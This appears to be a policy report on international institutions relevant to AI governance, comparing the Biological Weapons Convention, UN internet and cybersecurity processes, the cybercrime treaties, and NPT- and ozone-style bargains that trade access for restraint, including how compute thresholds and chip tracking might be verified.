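AI has also given security officials a reason to worry about the PABS databases. Health officials want laboratories to publish the sequences of dangerous viruses quickly so that companies can start work on vaccines. But developers can also use those sequences to train biological AI models, which might help someone design a worse virus. For this reason, the Arc Institute, an American research organization, chose to leave viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data for Evo 2, its model of DNA. No international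 forum has the job of deciding which sequences are too dangerous to train on, and the WHO's negotiators are already struggling to agree on what counts as a dangerous pathogen.

### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It covers germs and toxins "whatever their origin or method of production", including pathogens designed with an AI model. It binds 189 states but has no independent inspection body (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

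The Soviet Union, which helped draft the BWC, secretly expanded its weapons programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and other members had no right to inspect the site. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the military cause only in 1992.

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant facilities and accept visits. It would also have created an organization to investigate suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspections would not catch determined cheats and would expose its defence research and companies' trade secrets. That December it tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

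Both commercial interests and serious doubts about detection lay behind American opposition to the BWC inspection protocol. American drug companies had lobbied against intrusive visits, and the administration that rejected the protocol went to the WTO two years later to open European markets for biotech crops. The WTO has more than 600 staff, while the BWC's support unit, created in 2006, started with three. Detection was difficult because a weapons programme can hide in a small laboratory, use the same equipment as a vaccine maker and destroy the evidence in hours. But inspectors under the 1993 ban on chemical weapons have visited thousands of industrial sites without ruining the industry, so concern over trade secrets need not have ruled out inspections. The protocol would probably have missed some cheats and deterred others, and its critics in Washington compared it with perfect detection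 more often than with having no inspectors at all.

With no inspectors to call on, a state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council. Russia did this in 2022, when it accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. The Council rejected Russia's request for an investigation, with two votes in favour, three against and ten abstentions. The accusation was widely regarded as baseless, but an independent body could have checked it and rejected it with more authority than the accused governments' allies could.

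Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group in December 2022 to strengthen it. In a video message on 7 December 2026, António Guterres told the group that the BWC still has no way to verify compliance, no permanent body to assess new science and no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026). He warned that AI makes it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons. Khotcholava (2026) argues in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, that any new measures should cover AI-enabled risks as well as threats to agriculture.

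The working group decides by consensus, and developing countries have long wanted more help with peaceful biology alongside any new checks. In September 2025 President Trump promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the BWC with an AI verification system. This reversed the American position of 2001, but Guterres' description fifteen months later suggests that members have not built such a system.

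Frontier AI should be easier to verify than biological weapons in one respect. Inspectors often would not know where to look for a biological weapon, but they would know where to look for frontier training, which takes huge data centres that use as much electricity as a town. This advantage mostly disappears once a developer has trained the model, because a copy fits on a few hard drives. AI also starts from a worse legal position. States agreed in the 1970s that nobody should have biological weapons, but they have no comparable agreement on AI systems that their makers cannot control.

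American drug companies opposed inspections, whereas Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asked the Security Council in September 2026 for common tests of dangerous capabilities. But their request was in general terms. The drug companies objected once negotiators had drafted a specific right to enter their buildings, and nobody has yet shown such a draft to an AI company.

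## Do rival UN processes merge? The internet and cybersecurity record

Governments have never merged their biotechnology treaties, so the contradictions between them persist. Their record on digital technology is more mixed. Since the late 1990s they have set up rival processes, most of them at the UN, on who runs the internet, how states should behave in cyberspace and how to fight cybercrime. The two processes on state behaviour merged, but the internet dispute left two sets of telecommunications rules, and there are now two cybercrime treaties. AI already has overlapping organizations, and these cases give some idea of which of them might merge.

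### Who runs the internet?

ICANN, a non-profit company in California, coordinates the internet's names and numbers so that a web address leads to the same site everywhere. In the early 2000s it worked under a contract with the US Commerce Department. China, Brazil and many other governments objected to one country supervising a system that everyone used, and some wanted to move the job to the UN. They argued their case at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005.

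The United States would not give up its contract. In Tunis, governments agreed that they should all have an equal role in internet policy, without saying how. They also asked the Secretary-General to convene an Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting of governments, companies, engineers and civil society. They gave it no power to make decisions and no authority over ICANN. The IGF first met in Athens in 2006.

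Governments that wanted binding rules turned to the ITU. According to Pepper and Sharp of the American network company Cisco, 151 states met in Dubai in December 2012 to revise the ITU's 1988 telecommunications regulations. Russia, China and several Arab states had circulated a proposal that would have given governments equal rights to manage the internet's names and addresses. They withdrew it, but the final text still included articles on network security and bulk messages, and a non-binding resolution on the internet. Late in the conference, delegates settled a disputed sentence about states' access to telecommunications by a vote of 77 to 33, although the ITU had promised to work by consensus.

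The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia refused to sign the treaty, mainly because of the late wording on the internet (eWeek, *WCIT Treaty Talks End in Dubai With Walkout of U.S., Allies*). On 14 December, 89 states signed and 55 did not (Khalil, 2012, *89 nations sign controversial UN telecom treaty*). The ITU's head, Hamadoun Touré, spoke of a clear majority of member states (ITU, *Conference concludes in Dubai*), but the 89 signatories were a majority of the states present and less than half of the ITU's members.

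Fierce Wireless' *Fear and loathing at the WCIT* warned that the industry might now have two competing sets of rules. There are now two sets, because the 2012 regulations took effect among their parties in 2015 and other countries still use the 1988 regulations. The split has caused little practical trouble, since telephone and internet companies mostly exchange traffic under commercial contracts, so governments have had no urgent reason to repair it.

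The argument over ICANN cooled after October 2016, when the United States let its contract with ICANN lapse and handed supervision to the organizations and users that take part in it. Governments still disagreed about how much control states should have, and this nearly caused the UN's twenty-year review of the summit to fail in December 2025. According to Afnic, which runs France's .fr domain, delegations rejected the fourth draft, a compromise text, days before the deadline, and the Assembly's president had to intervene. UN DESA (2025), the UN's economic and social department, published that draft, which is dated 13 December. The Assembly adopted the outcome by consensus as resolution 80/173 on 17 December.

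The resolution is best known for making the IGF permanent, as Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* explains. Until then the Assembly had renewed its mandate for fixed terms, most recently for ten years in 2015. Speakers at the adoption still disagreed over whether states or a wider group should lead, according to Digital Watch's *Afternoon session*, and the next high-level review is in 2035. Governments also asked an internal task force to look at financing and report in 2027, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. That postponed the question poorer countries care about most. Governments could agree more easily on the IGF because making it permanent committed them only to further discussion.

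### Two groups on state behaviour in cyberspace

Russia first brought cybersecurity to the General Assembly in 1998. From 2004 the Assembly appointed a series of small groups of experts from selected governments. In 2015 a group of 20 agreed on eleven voluntary norms, including that states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in breach of international law. The next group ended in 2017 without a report, partly because its members disagreed about how the laws of war and self-defence apply online.

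In 2018 Russia proposed an open-ended working group, in which any state could take part, and the United States proposed another expert group. The General Assembly approved both. The Russian text passed by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, and the American one by 138 to 12, with 16 abstentions, according to the UN's *Resolutions of the 73rd session*. Since the Assembly has 193 members, at least 64 must have voted for both. Those states apparently did not mind having two groups, or did not want to offend either sponsor.

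Western governments objected to Russia's group on substantive as well as political grounds. APC, a network of civil society groups that works on internet policy, reported that some of these governments thought Russia was distorting norms that experts had already agreed on. Russia's supporters could answer that most countries had never been members of the expert groups.

The open-ended group and the 25-member expert group produced consensus reports within two months of each other in 2021, and diplomats from each side took part in both groups, according to *Importance of Russian-U.S. Resolution on Information Security* (2021) by the PIR Center, a Russian think tank. The open-ended group got the whole UN membership to endorse norms that a few governments had drafted. The expert group explained what each norm required and went further on international law. The two reports were compatible because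 both groups had started from the same 2015 text.

But two groups meant twice as many meetings. *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (Mráz and Filipová, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, found that the strain on smaller states added to demands for a single process. In late 2020, before the existing groups had finished, Russia proposed a second open-ended group for 2021 to 2025. The United States and its allies wanted the existing groups to finish before deciding, according to Digital Watch's *Two UN resolutions on OEWG and GGE adopted*. Russia's draft passed in the First Committee by 104 votes to 50, with 20 abstentions.

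A year later the United States and Russia sponsored a single resolution that endorsed the new open-ended group, and the committee approved it without a vote on 3 November 2021. The resolution's title joined the titles of the two rival texts. The Russian Mission to the UN counted 104 co-sponsors. The PIR Center, citing the newspaper Kommersant, linked the deal to the meeting of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin in Geneva that June.

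The joint text contained less than some supporters of a merger had wanted. Meyer (2021), in *Cyber Security at UN GA’s First Committee 2021*, pointed out that it did not mention a role for companies or civil society in the new group. He also disliked the phrase "information security", because it could imply that information itself is a threat. Russia had long used the phrase, while Western governments had avoided it.

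The rivalry soon started again. France, Egypt and about 50 other states wanted a permanent "programme of action" to put the existing norms into practice. Russia wanted to keep discussions in the open-ended group, with room to negotiate binding rules. In December 2022, ten months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly again passed two competing resolutions. France's called for a conference to set up the programme and passed by 156 votes to 7, with 14 abstentions. Russia's called for every proposal to be worked out by consensus inside the group and passed by 112 to 52, with 8 abstentions. If governments had carried out both, they could have had two tracks again from 2026.

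Mráz and Filipová trace how diplomats merged rival proposals for a UN cybersecurity forum. Brazil, India, South Africa and others asked for a single forum. Delegates gradually stopped defending their preferred model by name and instead listed the features they wanted, which made the models easier to combine. In 2023 they agreed on a permanent body that would report to the First Committee. Its 2024 working title included the terms "open-ended" and "action-oriented", so each side could recognize its own proposal.

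The open-ended group adopted its final report by consensus on 11 July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025). The Assembly endorsed the report that December in resolution 80/16, which set up a new body known for short as the Global Mechanism.

At the Global Mechanism's organizational session in March 2026, delegates elected Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador, as chair, but they could not agree on an agenda or on how to appoint people to run its two thematic groups (Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*). At the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, states adopted agendas for both 2026 and 2027 by consensus (EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*). The thematic groups, one on specific threats and one on capacity-building, were due to meet for the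 first time from 7 to 11 December.

Governments blocked 50 of the 92 outside organizations that applied to attend. One government's objection was enough to exclude an organization, and the government did not have to give a reason. Many of the 50 run networks or study attacks on them, so the delegates lost input from people who know how the incidents happen.

The old disagreement over binding rules also continues. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), a Russian-side account, reports that Russia used the July session to press for legally binding agreements. Western governments mostly want states to carry out the voluntary norms. Because the Mechanism works by consensus, any state can block either plan. EU Cyber Direct also doubts that states in a permanent body will feel the pressure they felt in the temporary groups, where they had to agree on texts before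 the mandates expired. The merger has saved small delegations time and kept the United States, Russia and China in one meeting, but it has not yet produced new obligations for any of them.

### Two cybercrime treaties

The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of European states, opened its Convention on Cybercrime for signature in Budapest in 2001. The Budapest Convention requires its parties to criminalize hacking and online fraud and to help each other collect electronic evidence. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) listed 82 parties in June. Countries outside Europe can join if the existing parties agree, but most of the countries that joined later had no part in writing the text.

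Russia belonged to the Council of Europe until 2022 but never signed its Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. It objected that a provision on access to data stored abroad infringed its sovereignty. A former Council official has called this a misreading of the provision, according to *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'* in Meduza, an independent Russian news outlet. Russia presented its own draft convention at a forum for security chiefs in 2016, then took the idea to the UN through the Third Committee, which deals with crime as well as human rights.

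Russia's campaign for a UN cybercrime treaty was a clear case of regime shifting. The early votes were close by UN standards. In 2018 a Russian resolution passed by 85 votes to 55, with 29 abstentions. Every country that the American think tank New America had classed as favouring an open internet voted no (*Breaking Down the Vote on Russia's New Cybercrime Resolution at the UN*). In December 2019 the Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to set up a committee to draft the treaty.

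Russia got the forum it wanted but not the text. According to Meduza, it had asked for a treaty covering extremism, subversion and discrediting the authorities, and got one mostly about hacking and fraud. Western governments had decided to negotiate instead of staying away, and the voting rule also helped them. At Brazil's request, the Assembly required a two-thirds majority on matters of substance if consensus failed, and Russia's 79 votes in 2019 were only 57 per cent of those cast for or against. The Assembly adopted the convention without a vote on 24 December 2024.

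Rights groups and technology companies still opposed the convention. Their main worry was that governments can use it to request electronic evidence about any "serious crime", which means one with a maximum sentence of at least four years, even if no computer was involved. For example, a government that punishes insults to the president with five years in prison could ask another government for a critic's private messages. The second government may refuse if it thinks the aim is to punish political opinions, but the convention does not require it to refuse, and a friendly government might comply.

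In October 2025, 72 states signed the UN cybercrime convention in Hanoi, according to TechCentral.ie's *UN member states sign cybercrime agreement despite industry, activist opposition* (2025). By 4 December 2026, 96 had signed, including Britain, Canada, Australia and two thirds of the EU's members, but not the United States (Propp, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*, 2026). India and Norway signed on 25 September.

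Ratification has been much slower. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect, and only Qatar, Azerbaijan and Viet Nam have ratified it. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime had expected it to take effect before long. The number of ratifications can also overstate how much states have committed to. In a reservation recorded in the Dutch government's treaty database under *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Qatar refused to be bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent, although protecting children was one of the strongest arguments for the convention. Russia plans to ratify with reservations of its own.

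Russia is trying again to secure offences that it failed to get into the convention. A UN meeting in January 2027 will consider a supplementary protocol. Anjum and Abdalla (2026) report in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* that Russia's draft covers extremism, public disorder and the criminal use of AI, while China wants to criminalise intentionally spreading false information with AI. The EU, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap in existing law before anyone adds offences. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention can already apply to crimes committed with AI, because it is not tied to a particular technology. If China's proposal succeeded, one of the first binding global rules on AI might concern speech, and it would come from a forum that few people think of as an AI forum.

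The Budapest Convention is still growing. Papua New Guinea joined in May 2026, and 13 more countries have been invited to join. Many states will probably belong to both this treaty and the UN cybercrime convention. This will usually be harmless because the core offences are similar, but police in one of these states could ask another for help under whichever treaty has weaker safeguards.

### Why only one pair merged

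The two cyber groups had much of their text in common, as did the two cybercrime treaties, so shared text alone cannot explain why only the groups merged. It did make their merger possible, because neither side had to give up its own norms.

Fatigue mattered more for the groups than for treaties because the groups' mandates expired. Every few years governments had to decide whether to pay for two processes again, and small delegations could ask for a single one. A treaty has no expiry date, and its parties have changed their laws and trained police to use it, so they would lose something by switching to another. The two versions of the telecommunications regulations lasted for the same reason, and because few companies noticed.

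Open membership also favoured Russia's group over the American expert group. Once all 193 states could attend one process, a separate one for 25 was hard to defend. The Budapest Convention was always more open than the expert group because it kept admitting countries from Africa, Asia and Latin America, so its members had less reason to give way.

The 2021 Geneva summit helped, but it cannot explain the 2025 agreement, when Russia was fighting in Ukraine and its relations with the West were far worse. Governments could still agree because the merged body required so little of them. Russia kept a veto through the consensus rule, and Western states avoided committing to a binding treaty. The groups merged partly because they were weak, and stronger groups might have stayed separate.

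For AI, this suggests that the Global Dialogue could fairly easily form links with the First Committee's exchanges on military AI, since both are open to all states and neither makes binding rules. A full merger is less likely because the Dialogue covers only non-military AI. China's WAICO will probably continue alongside any UN process because it has its own founding agreement, members and headquarters. The Council of Europe's AI convention will probably continue as well.

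### Is the Global Dialogue another Internet Governance Forum?

Governments created both bodies when they could not agree on who should have authority. Both meet for a few days a year, depend heavily on voluntary contributions and publish chairs' summaries instead of decisions.

The Dialogue differs from the IGF in that governments are supposed to reach "common understandings" at its 2027 session, whereas the IGF does not negotiate texts. The Dialogue can also draw on the Scientific Panel. But its future after the 2027 session is undecided, while the IGF is now permanent.

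In a few years, the best test of the Dialogue will be whether other forums use what it agrees. Twenty governments wrote the cyber norms in 2015, the whole UN endorsed them in 2021, and the Global Mechanism now works from them. If the Dialogue defined a serious AI incident and the United States and China used the definition in their warning channel, or a national regulator put it into law, the Dialogue would have achieved something hard to find in the IGF's record. It would also be a good sign if governments reported on what they had done since the last session.

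Another test is whether governments fight over the wording. States walked out in Dubai because an ITU treaty could bind them, but they have never had reason to walk out of the IGF over a text. Russia's draft on AI in the Second Committee in November 2026, and the 57 votes against it, suggest that some governments already think the Dialogue is worth influencing.

Supporters of the IGF can fairly say that a discussion forum is useful, since the IGF has kept governments, engineers and activists in regular contact for twenty years and has outlasted several attempts to replace it. But the internet worked during those years because ICANN and the engineers' standards bodies were running it. Frontier AI has no comparable organization in which rival developers settle safety rules together, so a Dialogue limited to discussion would leave much more undone.

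## Can access be exchanged for restraint?

Governments that speak in the development forums mostly want access to AI, while those that turn to the Security Council want limits on it. One agreement might cover both, with countries accepting limits on dangerous AI and inspections to verify them in return for technology, money or a say in the rules. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, argues that no binding regime on extreme risks will win broad support without such an exchange, because most countries would suspect the ones that already have the technology of "pulling up the ladder behind them".

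### Why a package can succeed where its halves fail

Suppose some countries, the hosts, have frontier developers and others, the newcomers, plan to build large data centres. The hosts want the newcomers to keep dangerous training runs out of those data centres and to admit inspectors. The hosts would gain 6 points from this, because an accident abroad could reach them, and the newcomers would lose 3 in business and independence. The newcomers want money, training and computing time. They would gain 5 points from these, and the hosts would lose 4 by providing them.

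| Agreement | Hosts | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Restraint only | +6 | −3 |
| Access only | −4 | +5 |
| Both | +2 | +2 |

The newcomers would not accept restraint without access, and the hosts would not give access without restraint, but both gain from the exchange. The numbers are only illustrative, and the result holds whenever each side values what it gets more than what it gives up.

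The package fails if either side doubts the other too much. If the newcomers think the help will arrive with probability *p*, they expect 5*p* − 3 points, so they should sign only if *p* is above 60 per cent. The hosts expect 6*q* − 4 points, where *q* is the probability that the newcomers keep to the limits, so they should sign only if *q* is above two thirds. A newcomer that takes the help and cheats gets 5 points instead of 2, so the hosts would insist on inspectors.

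Governments can reduce the danger by trading in instalments. If they split the deal into ten equal steps, a newcomer that gets nothing for its first step has lost only 0.3 points and can stop. But instalments don't protect against irreversible acts, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights.

### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, is the usual model. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, the same five that hold permanent seats on the Security Council. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and three articles set out most of the exchange:

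- Under Article III, the non-nuclear members let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material, through accounts, seals, cameras and inspections.
- Article IV gives every member an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members promise to share equipment, materials and knowledge as fully as possible.
- In Article VI, all members, including the five, promise to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

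The IAEA was founded in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. Critics see a conflict of interest, since an agency that encourages countries to build reactors has a reason to play down their dangers. The United States split its own Atomic Energy Commission in the 1970s partly for this reason. But promotion gives poorer countries something to gain from membership, and it may also help with hiring. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, suggests that technical experts may prefer an institution with an inspiring mission to one that only polices. This could matter for an AI agency, which would compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

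In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. Today there are nine, but Article IV probably doesn't deserve much of the credit. Many countries gave up the bomb because their neighbours did too. In return for their restraint, American allies such as West Germany and Japan received American protection more than technology.

Scholars also disagree about whether the technology made proliferation more likely. Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. Nicholas Miller replied in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian programmes also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and sanctions more costly.

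Both sides complain about the bargain. Non-nuclear states point out that the world still has roughly 12,000 warheads, most of them in American and Russian hands. The IAEA funds most of its inspections from members' compulsory dues but relies largely on voluntary contributions for technical help. Exporters also decide among themselves what to sell. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group after India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor in its 1974 test. In 2008 the group exempted India, which has never joined the NPT, from its main restriction, so India got the trade without the limits that NPT members had accepted in exchange for it.

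Governments that worry about proliferation answer that the treaty lets a country come close to a bomb legally. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The IAEA responded to Iraq's programme with the Additional Protocol, a stricter agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. Joining is voluntary, and Brazil, for one, has refused to accept more inspection while the nuclear powers keep their weapons. The nuclear powers' failure to keep their Article VI promise on disarmament has therefore made it harder to strengthen inspections under Article III.

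Stauffacher sees the NPT as both a model and a warning. He thinks an AI version would be credible only if access were "real, funded, and early".

### The ozone fund

Governments did better with the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. China and India at first stayed out because they thought it offered too little help to countries that were just beginning to buy refrigerators in large numbers. In 1990 the members agreed in London to create a Multilateral Fund. Donors promised $160 million for the first three years and up to $80 million more if large countries such as China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

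The fund pays "agreed incremental costs". If a Chinese factory has to replace its equipment to use a different coolant, the fund can cover the additional expense but not the cost of the factory. Its executive committee has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. When they cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two thirds of the votes, including a majority of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other.

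Developing countries that used little of the chemicals could also delay their cuts by ten years. Under the later schedule, rich countries had to phase out CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, apart from some exemptions. By then the substitutes were cheaper and better tested.

Members also had to stop trading the chemicals with non-members and stop importing some products that contained them, so a country that hoped to export refrigerators had to join or lose most of its customers.

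Donors have paid more than $4 billion into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund since 1991, and they agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026. Every UN member has joined the protocol. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and in 2022 scientists expected the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040.

No ozone agency inspects factories. Governments report their own figures, but scientists can check them by measuring ozone-depleting chemicals in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced at least 40 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement and emissions fell. A secret AI training run emits nothing that scientists could measure in the same way, although a very large data centre is hard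 to hide from satellites.

The ozone problem was also easier than AI because the largest donor gained so much from solving it. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it more than $3 trillion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By this estimate, the United States would have gained far more than it spent even if no other country had made cuts. American chemical companies could also sell the substitutes. The US government sees no comparable benefit in limiting frontier AI.

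### What the AI proposals would trade

OpenAI's leaders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in 2023, and António Guterres supported the idea. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment found that the search for a single institution had faded. The agent incidents of 2026 revived it. Dario Amodei asked developers to "pace the frontier" until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed him without supplying details. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*, OpenAI wanted an international organization that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) reported that Ivonne A-Baki, then one of eight candidates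 to succeed Guterres, wanted governments to regulate AI like nuclear weapons.

These are mostly proposals for restraint. The leaders who signed the Call for Control asked for both verification and wider access to expertise, but did not make one depend on the other. Guterres' proposed AI fund would not require recipients to limit anything. Donors could add safety conditions to the fund's payment targets, such as inspections of large data centres or incident reporting.

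*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a treaty-based laboratory to work on advanced AI under tight security. Members would share benefits such as scientific discoveries, even without access to the internal research. This would avoid giving every member dangerous capabilities, but most governments would have to trust a laboratory whose work they could not see.

Other plans depend more on trade. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of existing proposals, describes a scheme in which an international body would certify states that regulate AI properly. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as members of the ozone treaty did with non-members. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats access to advanced chips as the main reason for states to take part. This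 is a stronger incentive than the NPT's general promise to share nuclear technology, because the countries that control the chip supply can stop deliveries if a participant cheats.

Stauffacher's plan fits the UN most closely. He compares it with the rules governments wrote after the 2008 financial crisis for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system, leaving most banking regulation to each country. Binding AI rules would likewise cover only extreme risks, and only models that were trained with roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations and were well beyond earlier models in ability. Other countries would get shared regional computing centres, help adapting open models, and open models funded by development banks as public goods. His example is Apertus, which two Swiss universities published with its weights, data and training methods.

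He would have the Global Dialogue negotiate the bargain and the Scientific Panel review the threshold. Both would need new mandates, which the governments that limited their powers would have to agree to.

A say in the rules might be the cheapest benefit to offer. Guterres told the Bridgetown summit in November that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*. An AI fund with a committee like the ozone fund's would at least give them a say in how the money is spent.

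### Can anyone inspect software?

Nuclear weapons need uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh. Nabil argues in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* that AI depends more on data, algorithms and widely available knowledge, that private companies do most of the work on it, and that governments agree less about its dangers. An inspectorate designed for states and nuclear plants would therefore suit AI badly.

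The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, is also sceptical. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of AI governance, since nobody could lump together what was happening in Russia, China and the United States and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach based on some common criteria and minimum guarantees from the leading companies. This would be less than global control, but somebody would still have to check whether the companies kept to the guarantees.

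Supporters of inspection reply that training a frontier model still takes huge numbers of chips. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments track AI hardware, invest in monitoring chips and keep the supply chain concentrated, so that restraint remains possible if they ever judge it necessary. It also suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major data centres are.

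Counting chips would not show how dangerous a model is. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that nobody can currently put an upper bound on an AI system's capabilities. Tests can show that a model helps with a weapon, but they cannot prove that a more skilled user would fail where the testers did. Any threshold based on computation also weakens as methods improve. If developers needed half as much computation each year for the same result, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years. Regular reviews could lower the threshold, but inspectors would then have many more data centres to watch.

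A bargain that depended on checking finished models, and not only training runs, would probably fail the two-thirds test in the example.

### Would access spread the danger?

Regional computing centres would put chips in more countries, but the recommendations in *The Closing Window* depend on keeping the supply of chips easy to track, so donors cannot fully achieve both aims. India's 1974 nuclear test also shows that a recipient can turn peaceful help to another purpose years later.

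Donors can lower the risk by letting countries use AI without giving them the means to build dangerous systems. A health ministry could run a model in a monitored data centre abroad, or receive vaccines and crop forecasts that others had produced with AI. But many governments want to escape this kind of dependence, so the safest access is often the least attractive. Stauffacher writes that attacks on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting. Xinhua reported that President Emmanuel Macron wanted France to be able to audit the models it uses "rather than depend on a handful of private actors". Regional centres that admit inspectors are a reasonable compromise, provided the inspectors have a right to return.

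Companies already decide who gets the most capable models. Anthropic kept its Claude Mythos Preview model from public release and gave access to about 40 technology firms and selected institutions, according to UN Today, a magazine for international civil servants. The model could find weaknesses in critical infrastructure, so early access helps defenders repair them. An agreement could extend such access to the people who protect hospitals and power grids in poorer countries. That would require little from the developers, and in this case wider access would improve safety by making attacks harder.

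### Why would the leading states pay?

The United States and China may see no need to pay other states for restraint if they can impose it. In the example, the hosts gain 2 points by paying the newcomers. If they could get the same restraint by withholding chips, at a cost of 1 point in lost sales, they would gain 5. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes roughly this approach to states outside the agreement, starting with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment and moving to sanctions and stronger measures if necessary.

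Coercion works only while a few countries control the chips, and it gives everyone else a reason to find another supplier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that sharing AI could also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. The United States and China are competing for partners through Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization. This competition could make both more generous, but it would also tempt them to drop safety conditions that put customers off.

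Countries without leading developers could also make their restraint worth more by becoming able to build frontier models themselves. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that they could build competitive models by pooling their computing power, and reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China. Keeping up would take much more investment, and most G77 countries could contribute little. A credible plan would strengthen the bargaining position of Europe, Japan or India, but it might also add another competitor to the race the bargain was supposed to slow. African governments have more leverage in the WHO's pathogen-sharing talks than over AI, because they have samples that others want.

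The harder problem is that most of the countries asking for access are not building the systems that security officials fear, so they can offer only a promise not to host dangerous training in future. The most important promise is therefore one of restraint by the countries that are building those systems. Its nuclear equivalent is the disarmament commitment in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the part of the nuclear bargain that the great powers have kept least well. In the ozone case, rich countries cut their own use of ozone-depleting chemicals first and then paid others to follow.

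American and Chinese leaders would also want to know when the limits would end. Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that broad limits mean giving up some of AI's benefits, so most proposals plan for an end. He also describes a scheme in which signatories would hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and any one of them could halt development by withholding its key. This would greatly reduce the need for trust, but it is hard to imagine either government letting its rival shut down its data centres. For newcomers, the risk is that the limits expire before the promised help arrives, and the leaders resume with their advantage intact. Newcomers should therefore ask that the agreement not end until the help is delivered.

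A smaller trade could start without the United States or China. Some signatories of the Call for Control, such as Germany and Norway, could pay, and others, such as Kenya, want more capacity. Kenya could agree to register large data centres and report serious incidents, and the donors could pay for a laboratory in Nairobi to test the models that Kenyans use. This would do little to restrain today's frontier developers, but it would let both sides find out whether the money arrives and the inspections work before more depends on them.
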